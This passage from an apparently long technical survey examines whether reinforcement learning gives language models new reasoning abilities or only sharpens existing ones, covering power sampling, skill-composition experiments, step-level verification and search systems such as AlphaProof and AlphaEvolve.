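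|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics and beat it on programming, and on MATH-500 it kept the base model's coverage at large k. But lowering the temperature alone provided about two thirds to three quarters of the improvement in each row. Power sampling's large lead over GRPO in the last row is weak evidence for the method, because GRPO training had made that model worse at programming.

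### Whether sharpening explains the gain

Zhang and colleagues tested power sampling with the same settings for α and the number of repetitions. On MATH-500, it raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.5 points for three base models, which was 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. This conflicts less with Karan and Du's results than it seems to, because Zhang and colleagues' ordinary samples already used a temperature of 0.6, and Karan and Du's improvement over low-temperature sampling on MATH-500 was only 3 to 8 points.

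On the harder AIME problems there was no consistent gain. "Greedy" means always writing the most likely next token.

| Model and year | Greedy | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 2024 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, 2025 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, 2025 | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

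The share of these long solutions with no final answer rose from 12% to 22% under the sampler, and the share that ended in repetition doubled. The AIME result therefore shows that this sampler can't replace reinforcement learning on hard problems, but not what samples from the true target would achieve.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that practical samplers never get close to that target. They found that at high α the Metropolis–Hastings method mostly accepts whatever is more likely, as a simple uphill search would. They raise a similar objection to later methods, including the one in *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), which avoids repeated rewriting. On MATH-500, a much simpler procedure did about as well as a newer power sampler. It writes 16 solutions at once and, after every 64 tokens, continues from copies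 of only the four most likely. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for the power sampler and 63.1% for sampling at a low temperature.

Talwar and colleagues then fine-tuned models to match the target more closely. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this gave the best results of any method they tried, with 78.4% on MATH-500, but it made the pretrained version's answers much too short. Longer texts tend to be less probable, so raising each text's probability to a power favours short ones. Reinforcement learning instead doubled the length of the solutions from Zhang and colleagues' model, so it did not simply make the base model's most likely texts more likely.

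"Sharpening" can still describe the gain more loosely, to mean that training makes correct solutions more common without adding new ones. Power sampling doesn't test this claim, which is about which problems the model can solve.

### Changes inside the model

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for the accuracy gain in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each set of activations as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a line break or an arithmetic sign. The researchers trained one dictionary on the starting model and all the saved stages of reinforcement learning, so each feature meant the same thing at every stage.

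In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, only about ten features changed substantially. Most of those that grew stronger respond to arithmetic signs, the edges of formulas and the starts of new steps. To test whether these features cause the gain, Du and colleagues added their directions to the starting model's activations as it wrote, which is called steering. The paper puts the recovery at around 80% of the gain, but its detailed results show that the gain was mostly in the format of the answer:

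| Measure | Starting model | With steering | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and in the required format | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Correct in any format | 27.5% | 33.3% | 30.8% |
| In the required format, right or wrong | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

The starting model already reached the right answer more than a quarter of the time, but it usually didn't mark that answer the way the grader required. Both training and steering mostly fixed this. The differences in the second row are within the margin of error, so the experiment shows steering can reproduce a formatting habit but provides little evidence about reasoning.

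Another 2,000 steps of training did improve the mathematics, raising the share of answers correct in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues also found a set of features that the trained model needs for arithmetic. Switching them off lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, but adding them to the starting model recovered only 6 points of a 34-point gain. These features stayed active throughout a solution in the trained model but faded in the starting model. Pushing the model in a fixed direction can't reproduce this improvement, much as a fixed rule can't reproduce the benefit of a well-placed "Wait".

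Another test used 29 GSM8K problems that a related model had got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 samples and was right 23.5% of the time on average, so it could already produce correct solutions fairly often.

### Whether better choices are a new ability

The argument against calling this a new ability is that the starting model could already produce the steps it needed. Yang had language models identify the step that separated a trained model's correct solution from its starting model's wrong one. In the random sample of reliability gains, they found 26 such steps, and all 26 also appeared in the starting model's other attempts. The starting model had solved each of these problems at least once, so we would expect its correct attempts to contain the step. The stronger evidence is that in 17 of the 26 cases, it also wrote the step in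 a wrong attempt and then failed to carry it through.

But a base model that can produce each step of a solution may still fail to choose the right steps, just as a beginner at chess can make any single move that a grandmaster makes but can't reliably choose the right one. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the base model's uncertainty is a good guide to where the trained model's predictions will differ from its own, but using the base model's top choices at those points recovers little of the accuracy gain.

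The number of borrowed tokens also matters, because the base model can be likely to produce each of the roughly 250 tokens but unlikely to produce the whole series.

The base model usually solves the problems in these studies within tens or hundreds of samples, so by the standard of effective support, training has fairly clearly made existing successes more frequent. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish that reinforcement learning creates new lines of reasoning. The conclusion could be different for longer problems. If training raises the chance of getting each step right from 90% to 99%, success on a ten-step problem rises from 35% to 90%, which looks like better reliability. On a 100-step problem, the same improvement raises success from about 1 in 38,000 to 37%, which would count as reach under any of the sampling budgets used here.

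## Learning to combine skills the base model already has

When a trained model solves a problem that its base model failed, it is hard to know whether the base model could already produce the solution. Pretraining data are vast and often secret, so the base model may have been trained on something very similar. Synthetic tasks avoid this problem because the experimenter invents the skills, teaches the model some of them, and knows which combinations it has never practised.

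In the simplest case, the model has two skills, f and g. It can work out f(x) and g(x) but has never produced f(g(x)). If rewarding correct answers is enough to teach it the combination, reinforcement learning can create new solutions from skills the model already has.

### One function inside another

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* with 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by reversing it or removing its vowels. The functions had names such as func_16, which gave no clue to what they did. A Level 1 problem applies one function, a Level 2 problem applies a second function to the output of the first, and so on.

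Training had two stages:

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read a function's code and predicted its output. The researchers kept the correct solutions, deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of the resulting examples. The model then had to know all 25 functions by name.
2. In the second stage the model saw only names. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers on problems built from some of the functions, and the test problems used the others.

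For comparison, the researchers also tried rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own correct solutions.

| Second stage | Accuracy at Level 2 | Accuracy at Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on Level 1 | under 25% | near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on Level 2 | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on Level 2 | 64% | 27% |

More practice on single functions barely helped with deeper problems. Practice on pairs helped with chains of three and raised accuracy on chains of four from 1% to about 15%.

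The gain at Level 3 is weak evidence against the claim that training never takes a model beyond its base, because accuracy there was already about 5% before reinforcement learning. If every problem had that success rate, 64 samples would solve 96% of them. Level 5 is a better test. The lead there of a model trained on a mixture of Levels 1 and 2 over its starting model grew from 4 points with one sample to about 25 points with roughly 1,000. On Levels 1 and 2, the lead shrank as the number of samples grew, as it did on Yue and colleagues' mathematics benchmarks.

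Training also changed the kind of mistake the model made. Before reinforcement learning, more than half of the failures on Level 3 problems came from ignoring the nesting altogether, for example by analysing only one of the functions. After training on Level 2, these failures disappeared, and the most common mistake was getting a single function wrong.

That change also suggests a less exciting explanation for part of the result. Llama's training data surely included a lot of code with nested function calls. The first stage then trained it only on problems with one function, which may have taught it to stop after one. Reinforcement learning may have partly undone that.

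The habit can't easily explain the results on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basic skills for both Countdown and the string tasks, then used reinforcement learning only on the string tasks. Accuracy on Countdown puzzles with three numbers was about 17% without reinforcement learning, 20% after training on single string functions and 35% after training that included pairs of functions. A model that had practised the pairs but had never learned the Countdown basics failed completely.

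### Training at the edge of competence

Llama's pretraining data are still unknown, so Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) also controlled pretraining in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems, each needing between 2 and 10 arithmetic operations. They then ran GRPO separately on four ranges of difficulty, with 200,000 samples each. They counted a solution as correct only if every step matched the true one, which rules out lucky guesses.

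The effect depended on the difficulty of both the test and the training problems:

- On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range it used.
- Training on 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on problems of that length and also on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model's pass@128 was close to zero.
- The gains vanished when the training problems were too easy or too hard. The largest gain in pass@128 was 42%.

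The researchers call the range from 11 to 14 the model's "edge of competence". The base model usually failed there but succeeded often enough for training to have something to reward.

In the first result, the base model's pass@128 on problems with 2 to 10 operations was already almost perfect, so no method could have raised it much. Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities on such problems, but this score can't show whether the model also learned something new.

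Both they and Yuan and colleagues use this ceiling to explain the negative results on standard benchmarks. The ceiling can explain why coverage doesn't rise there, but not why it falls. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the trained models newly failed more problems than they newly solved, which requires a further cause, such as overtraining.

A second experiment varied the skills instead of the difficulty. During pretraining, the model learned to solve problems with up to 20 operations in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but saw only problems with two operations in a second setting. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the model never learned to handle it. At 1%, it learned to solve problems there with as many as 20 operations by combining long chains of reasoning from the first setting with the basic facts of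 the second.

### New structures and new steps

Most of these tests make a familiar chain longer. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) distinguished longer chains from new arrangements of skills. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers, but left out every puzzle whose solution has the form A/B + C or any four-number extension of it, such as A/(B + C) + D. The model still learned to use the missing forms.

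The base model could already write expressions of each form, but it very rarely used a form on the puzzles that form solves, even with 512 times the sampling budget used in training. Training taught the model to tell when a form is useful.

Problems with the same number of steps varied in difficulty depending on how the steps were arranged. Among four-number expressions whose last operation was division, the small model's answers were right 88% of the time when it divided one pair by another, as in (A + B)/(C + D), and 61% when it divided one number by an expression containing the other three. In the harder case, the model has to write "A divided by" before it has worked out the rest of the expression.

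*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a model that took steps its pretraining data didn't contain. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe pretrained the model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings. If b can expand into dff, for example, then dff can contract back into b. The pretraining data contained chains of these single rewrites. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for contracting a long string to the right symbol within 256 tokens.

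At Level 1, the ordinary solution fits into 256 tokens. At each higher level it is one step longer, so the model has to find a shorter way. The base model's coverage of 16 new problems per level was as follows:

| Samples per problem | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 | 50% | 13% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 63% | 19% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

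The model failed all 1,024 attempts on each of the 32 hardest problems, which puts its average success rate on them below about 0.01%. After reinforcement learning on Levels 1 to 3, the model could solve problems at Levels 4 and 5 within 16 samples.

The model did this by merging steps. If ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, then bae can contract directly to a. The researchers knew every rule, so they could check whether each merged step was valid. Valid merged steps began to spread after about 5,000 training steps and outnumbered ordinary steps after about 12,500. The model reused the same merged steps across problems.

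Rejection fine-tuning also produced plenty of shortcuts, but many were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the difference to GRPO's use of failures. Suppose 4 of 16 samples succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of the successes and 9 of the failures. With GRPO, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so the shortcut's total advantage is 2 × 1.73 − 9 × 0.58, or about −1.7, and training makes it rarer. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to copy every step of the successes, including the invalid shortcut in two of them.

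This is the clearest case in this group of reinforcement learning going beyond a base model, but the task was hard because length was limited. With more tokens, the base model might have finished the ordinary solution. The gain therefore partly resembles the gains Yang measured from finishing solutions, except that here the model had to find new steps to save space. The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. Within 16 samples, the trained model found compressed solutions that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024.

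### Practising skills separately or together

If a task requires several skills, a developer could train each one separately, which makes the problems easier and the answers simpler to check. Two 2026 studies compared this with training on the combined task.

In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) used string functions like those of Yuan and colleagues and added rules that determine which earlier outputs each step receives. They fine-tuned a model on worked three-step solutions, then trained it for 300 steps with one of the two kinds of reinforcement learning and tested it on unseen four-step combinations.

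| Training | Accuracy on unseen four-step problems |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 4.8% |
| Plus reinforcement learning on single skills | 14.8% |
| Plus reinforcement learning on three-step problems | 42.6% |

Single-skill training tripled accuracy here. One likely reason is that the fine-tuning had already shown the model how to connect steps, so better single steps made the whole chain more likely to work. But combined practice added almost four times as many points.

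The researchers also removed 8 of the 24 skills from reinforcement learning and then put them back. Accuracy on deeper combinations recovered poorly when the skills returned as single-step problems, but largely recovered when they returned inside combinations.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with data structures, which are ways for a program to organise information. A single-skill problem requires one insertion into, or deletion from, a list or tree. A combined problem requires a series of these operations and is graded only on the final state. Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations improved its performance on those but helped little with a series, while training on a series improved both. Two other models showed the same pattern on mixed insertions and deletions.

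The models trained on combined problems practised more operations than the others, because each combined problem contains several operations and all the models trained for the same number of steps. This extra practice can't fully explain their advantage. In the hardest task, which splits a computation into branches and merges the results, every model was close to perfect on the single operations. The model trained on single operations still fell to almost zero on the full task as the problems grew. The model trained on full tasks also declined steeply, but did much better.

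He, Li and colleagues offer a reason why training on whole problems helps with single operations more than the reverse. A model that solves whole problems must usually get the first operation right, so success on a series implies some skill at single operations. Skill at single operations doesn't ensure success on a series, because small errors add up and later steps start from states that rarely occur in single-operation practice.

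The pattern also appears outside artificial puzzles. In a small test on BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, training on requests that need one call didn't carry over well to requests that need several. In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning on separate skills, models often scored above 69% on each skill but in almost all cases failed when one problem required two of them together.

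### When mastering every component is not enough

Qu proposes two measurements before training to predict what reinforcement learning can do. The first is full-solution support, measured as pass@k with as many samples as is practical. The second is coverage of the component skills. The tester splits a correct solution into steps, gives the model the right starting point for each step and names the operation to perform. The problem's score is the lowest success rate among the steps, so a solution whose steps succeed 99%, 95% and 40% of the time scores 40%.

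Together, the two measurements define three regimes:

| Regime | Complete solutions | Component skills | What reinforcement learning can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Within reach of sampling | Reliable | Make existing solutions more frequent |
| Composition-limited | Rare or never seen | Reliable | Learn the combination, if some attempts earn a reward |
| Acquisition-limited | Rare or never seen | At least one is missing | Very little until the model learns the missing skill |

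In a fourth, theoretically possible case, a model solves the whole problem but fails the tests of its components. Qu treats this as a sign that the tests are flawed, or that the model is using a different method or a shortcut.

Qu tested these regimes with the string-editing puzzles described earlier, which used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9. Applying F and then G to 47120 gives 71204 and then 01204. Each test problem was a series of two to four operations, with at least one F and one G.

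The three small models that failed every test problem had learned F and G separately and performed each almost perfectly. Qu also applied the same reinforcement learning to versions trained on 100 or 300 worked examples of combinations. The table gives accuracy before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | No examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 75.1% → 98.8% |
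| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 19.2% → 86.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

Without examples, only Gemma improved, because it solved a few training problems early on. A hundred examples were enough for all three models to start improving.

Qu also trained versions that had learned F but not G. Given 100 examples of combinations, these versions never solved a test problem, either before or after reinforcement learning. The same 100 examples produced complete solutions only in versions that had already learned both operations.

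With 300 examples, the versions without separate training in G solved between 2% and 9% of the problems within 64 attempts, and reinforcement learning raised their accuracy to between 17% and 40%. Before reinforcement learning, these versions failed almost every test of G by itself, although they could use it within a solution. Someone relying on the component tests would have expected reinforcement learning to fail, while the few complete solutions correctly indicated a gain. Qu accepts that the experiments don't establish that measuring components improves predictions beyond measuring complete solutions.

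Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found a similar barrier in arithmetic with 11 renamed numbers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on two kinds of problem, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five such problems. Accuracy on these longer chains rose substantially if the fine-tuning data included chains of two. Without those examples, it didn't improve at all, even though the model could do each part.

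They describe this as in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues. The results may differ because the two teams began reinforcement learning with combinations of different lengths. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, the easiest combination, and discarded any group of 16 samples that were all wrong, so their model learned only from pairs it could sometimes solve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of at least three.

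Lucky guesses may also have played a part. With 11 possible answers, a group of eight uniformly random guesses would include at least one correct answer 53% of the time. A model could therefore earn rewards regularly without connecting the parts properly, and it would not learn to connect them from those rewards.

### What is left of the strong claim

These experiments contradict the strong claim that reinforcement learning never extends a base model's effective support. Abdulsalam and colleagues knew exactly what data their model had been trained on. At some levels, the model failed in all of more than a thousand attempts at each problem, yet reached solutions after reinforcement learning. The gains at 15 to 20 operations and at Level 5 of the string task are also evidence against the claim, which is too strong even for ordinary GRPO with rewards only for final answers.

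All of these results are consistent with the weak claim that a model must have some success before it can learn anything from outcome rewards. Each successful run included problems that the model could already solve occasionally. In one study these were pairs of functions, and in another they were problems with 11 to 14 operations. In the rewriting task, 60% of the training problems were at the easiest level. Training made the model solve such problems reliably, and what it learned from them let it solve harder ones.

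Kong and colleagues give a formula for one step of this process. Let p be the share of samples that contain some useful move, such as passing one function's output to the next, and let Δ be how much more often those samples succeed than the rest. Then

share of successful samples with the move − p = p × (1 − p) × Δ / overall success rate

Suppose the model makes the move in 2% of samples, and succeeds in 50% of samples with the move and 1% of those without it. About 51% of the successful samples then contain the move, so rewarding success makes it much more common. If the model never makes the move, p is zero and so is the right-hand side, however valuable the move would be.

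None of these experiments shows reinforcement learning teaching a model a component skill it lacked entirely. Qu's models without G stayed at zero until they saw enough worked combinations, and the word-problem model never learned a setting that was absent from its pretraining. The results therefore support a conditional claim instead of the strong one. Reinforcement learning can go well beyond the base model's complete solutions if the model already has the component skills and some combination of them already earns a reward. If no combination does, further training on suitable examples can provide the first successes.

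### What small synthetic tasks leave out

The models in the controlled training experiments had between 100 million and 8 billion parameters. Larger models may combine skills more readily before reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning would add less.

The difficulty of synthetic tasks is also easy to adjust. An experimenter can create problems slightly beyond the model's ability by adding one more function or operation. In mathematics or programming, developers have to find such problems, and a hard problem may have no easier version that requires the same method.

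Real skills are also harder to separate. A string function either gives the right output or doesn't, but a proof can usually be broken into steps in several ways, and much of the difficulty may lie in seeing which idea applies. The Countdown experiment by Park and colleagues comes closest to testing that ability, since their model had to recognise which form of expression a puzzle needed. In most of the other tasks, the problem lists the operations in order, so the model only has to carry them out.

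The evidence for transfer to new tasks is limited. Training on string functions roughly doubled accuracy on three-number Countdown puzzles, but the trained model solved only about 6% of four-number puzzles. He, Li and colleagues found that training on combined tasks only modestly improved accuracy on problems that also required an unfamiliar skill, such as working in several dimensions.

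## Building solutions from steps that are each likely

A model may be able to produce every step of a solution and still almost never produce all of them in one attempt. One remedy is to train the model on combinations of steps. Another, which can work without changing the model, is to check partial work and keep the good steps when a later one fails.

Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.3, provided the earlier steps are right. The whole solution is then right with probability 0.3^20, so sampling whole solutions would take about 29 billion attempts on average to get a correct one. If the system can instead check each step perfectly and resample it until it is right, each step takes about 3.3 tries on average, and all 20 steps take about 67 tries.

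Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's theorems on process rewards depend on the same reduction in the number of tries. The model needs a usable chance of writing each next step correctly, rather than the whole solution, but it needs that chance at every step. If it wrote one of the 20 steps correctly only once in a million tries, the total would be about a million tries. If it never wrote one of the steps correctly, it could not complete the solution.

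Checking less often saves fewer steps. If the system can check only after every fifth step, each block of five is right with probability 0.00243, and the four blocks take about 8,200 steps in total.

### What the check has to detect

A useful check has to assess whether a correct solution can still follow from the work so far, because a step can be valid without helping to reach one. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal score for partial work as the average quality of the answers the base model would produce by continuing from that point. For right-or-wrong answers, this is the base model's chance of finishing correctly. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible, so many systems use a scorer trained on sampled completions.

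Small error rates in the check add up over a long solution. If the check accepts every correct step and a share f of the wrong ones, an accepted step is correct with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7f), and all 20 steps must be correct. The last column assumes that a perfect final check rejects wrong solutions and that the system starts again after each rejection.

| Wrong steps accepted | Finished solutions that are right | Average steps drawn per right solution |
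|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 67 |
| 1% | 63% | 103 |
| 5% | 11% | about 540 |
| 10% | 1.5% | about 3,600 |
| 20% | 0.05% | about 96,000 |

Even the worst check in the table saves an enormous amount of work over sampling whole solutions. But without the final check, a system that accepts 10% of wrong steps would return a wrong solution more than 98% of the time.

A system can also reach a dead end, where no correct solution can follow from what it has written so far. Redrawing the next step won't help, so the system has to backtrack by erasing some of its work. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) tested this on partial texts after which a language model had made a mistake. Continuing from those texts gave a correct result 33% of the time. Erasing the last token first raised this to 37%, and erasing the last eight raised it to 79%, so the problem had probably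 begun well before the visible error.

Backtracking also lets a method use scores that arrive late. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which the score for each step arrives one step late. A method that only moves forward can't use the score to choose the current step, so it does no better than the base model, but a method that backtracks can use it to undo the previous step. Their algorithm moves at random between partial solutions, adding or erasing a step with probabilities that depend on the score and the base model. They prove that for many kinds of scoring error, this stops the errors from building up as solutions get longer.

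Tree search, revision and evolutionary search all keep partial work, but they keep different things.

| Method | What goes in | What the system keeps | Probability that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | A problem, a model that proposes steps and a scorer | The positions reached so far and their scores | That the model proposes a useful next step and the scorer ranks it high enough to follow |
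| Revision | A problem and a tool that reports errors | The current draft and notes on earlier failures | That further edits bring the draft closer to passing |
| Evolutionary search | A starting candidate and a program that scores candidates | A pool of good candidates | That a change to one of them produces a better one |

### Tree search over proofs

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean. As Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, explain, a network with 3 billion parameters reads the goals that remain to be proved. It proposes several tactics, which are commands that each advance the proof, and estimates how many more the proof will need. Lean runs the tactics, rejects invalid ones and returns the new goals. At each position, the search follows the tactic with the highest value of

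estimated value + c × model's preference for the tactic × √(visits to the position) / (visits to the tactic + 1)

The second part shrinks as the search repeats a tactic, so the search goes on to try other branches. The network also proposes more tactics at positions the search visits often, which gives less likely ones a chance to appear.

Lean guarantees that each tactic is legal, but a legal tactic can still lead to a dead end. The network's estimate has to steer the search away from dead ends. If the estimate is wrong, the search wastes time, but Lean still won't accept a false proof.

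Some tactics split a goal into independent parts, which AlphaProof then works on separately. If the solution in the 20-step example split into two independent halves, sampling each half until it was right would take about 340,000 attempts in total instead of 29 billion.

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. It solved 33.2% with two minutes per problem on one TPU, Google's AI chip, and 43.7% with 12 TPU hours. But more search couldn't make up for poor proposals. The fully trained network solved about 30% of the problems with only 300 search steps, while earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with vastly more.

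### Training on variants of one problem

When search fails, AlphaProof can train on the problem it is trying to solve. Training on that target alone would stall, so Hubert and colleagues create easier or related problems around it:

1. Google's Gemini model writes variants of the target, such as special cases, generalisations and lemmas that might help. A program adds others by changing the assumptions or goals.
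2. Promising variants become seeds for more, for up to 15 rounds. The result is hundreds of thousands of valid Lean statements for each target.
3. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove the variants and the target. It gives priority to statements it has rarely tried or solves only some of the time.
4. The network learns from the successful attempts, and training on the target stops when AlphaProof proves it.

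The first successes can therefore come from the variants, as long as what the network learns from them transfers to the target.

With 50 TPU days of this training per problem, AlphaProof solved 53.9% of the IMO set, and with 500 it solved 58.3%. But 50 TPU days is 100 times as much computation as the 12 TPU hours of search that solved 43.7%. Search had gained about 4 points for each tenfold increase in computation. If that had continued, search alone would have reached about 52% with 50 TPU days and 56% with 500. Search may well have levelled off before then, but we can't tell from the published scores how much of the gain came from training rather than extra computation.

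At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, after two to three days of training for each. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini first proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. This worked only because the right answer was among the candidates.

### Revision after error messages

Newer systems often let a general language model write long stretches of a proof, read Lean's error messages and repair the draft. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version built at Meta. The model edits a Lean file and, after each edit, receives the errors and the remaining goals. If a finished draft fails the final check, a model summarises what has and hasn't worked. Work then continues on the same file, with the summary replacing the full history.

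These revisions aren't independent samples, so the pass@k formula doesn't apply to them. Some successful attempts used as many as 1,123 summaries, but each attempt still counts as one, so a pass@1 score for such a system is very different from the probability that a single sample is correct.

In h1, GPT-5.5 solved 670 of the 672 undergraduate competition problems in PutnamBench with one attempt each. The weaker DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 89.0%. Another tool-using agent with the same DeepSeek model solved 54.5% of a 200-problem subset with 32 attempts at each problem. This suggests that continuing one attempt can be much better than starting again, though the problems differed and the budgets may have too.

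*Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) compares independent sampling with revision on one problem. Ten rounds of independent sampling failed, while revision succeeded in five. This is weak evidence, since ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26% per round.

Checking can take little time. In *Eureka* (2026), a system that also revises Lean proofs, checking took 9% of the running time and generating text took 86%. Checking also matters a great deal on research problems. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind project on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, in which only 6.5% of 200 graded candidate solutions were "meaningfully correct".

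Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem. For example, h1 produced a short "disproof" of the Poincaré conjecture, which has been proved true, because the Lean version left out an assumption. The disproof was valid for the statement as written.

### Keeping a pool of good candidates

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, improves programs by evolutionary search. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the process. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. The system draws programs from its database, language models change them, and the evaluator scores the results. Only the top-ranked correct programs go back into the database. The selection also preserves some variety, so that one early success doesn't dominate the database.

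For mathematical problems, the programs are often search methods rather than answers. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) points out that one compute-intensive call to a language model can then produce a method that runs many times, using little compute each time.

Evolutionary search needs scores that distinguish better failures from worse ones. Simply accepting or rejecting a proof gives all failures the same score, so AlphaProof Nexus, a later Google DeepMind system, keeps incomplete proofs. *OEIS Open* (2026) explains that the system's pool contains Lean files that compile but leave some subgoals unproved. Language models revise these files, and can send individual subgoals to AlphaProof, until one file has no gaps left.

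Nexus resolved nine open statements from the Erdős collection, but the pool may not have been essential. According to *Eureka*, a basic loop of writing and checking proofs matched those successes, though it cost more on the hardest problems. Moalla and colleagues found that h1 outperformed the full Nexus system on five open Erdős problems with the same language model and at equal or lower cost.

### Learning from a single open problem

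*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) combined a pool of earlier solutions with reinforcement learning on one problem at a time. The starting model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that had already been trained to reason. For each problem, it made 512 attempts in each of 50 training steps, or 25,600 in total, which cost about $500. In most attempts, the model tried to improve a solution from the pool. When choosing which solution to improve, the system favoured those that had led to the best results so far, with a bonus for those it had rarely tried.

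The training objective also favoured the best attempts over a good average. Each attempt with reward R got an advantage, before a penalty for drifting from the starting model, of

e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR)) − 1

With β = 2 and three attempts that earn rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the advantages are −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60. Subtracting the average reward would give −1, 0 and +1. The new objective makes the middle attempt less likely because only the best solution matters here.

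One task was to write a fast program for a calculation on a graphics chip. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested reuse and training separately, with the same number of attempts each time. The table gives the best program's running time in microseconds. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

| | No training | Training on the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt starts from scratch | 5,352 | 5,274 |
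| Attempts start from earlier solutions | 2,061 | 1,203 |

Reusing partial progress made by far the largest difference. Training barely helped without reuse, but the two together beat the human record. Training with reuse and the ordinary average-reward objective gave a best time of 1,986, hardly better than with no training. These results come from one run per setting on one task.

The team also published the starting model's results from sampling alone on Erdős's minimum overlap problem, an open problem in number theory. The problem is to find a mathematical object that proves the lowest possible upper bound on a constant.

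| Method | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.380924 |
| Best of 25,600 independent samples | 0.380906 |
| Training and reuse | 0.380876 |

The starting model could already beat the published record with enough independent samples, but training and reuse produced a better bound with the same number of samples. Ordinary computation also helped, since each attempt was a program that could run its own numerical search for up to ten minutes.

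The method didn't set a record on every problem. It works only when rewards vary continuously, so it can't yet be used when the only result is "proved" or "not proved". *CURIO* (2026), a later project on learning at test time, also chose seven problems where a program can give each valid candidate a numerical score.

### What proofs of open problems show

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than n, as n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks towards zero as n grows. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for a fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

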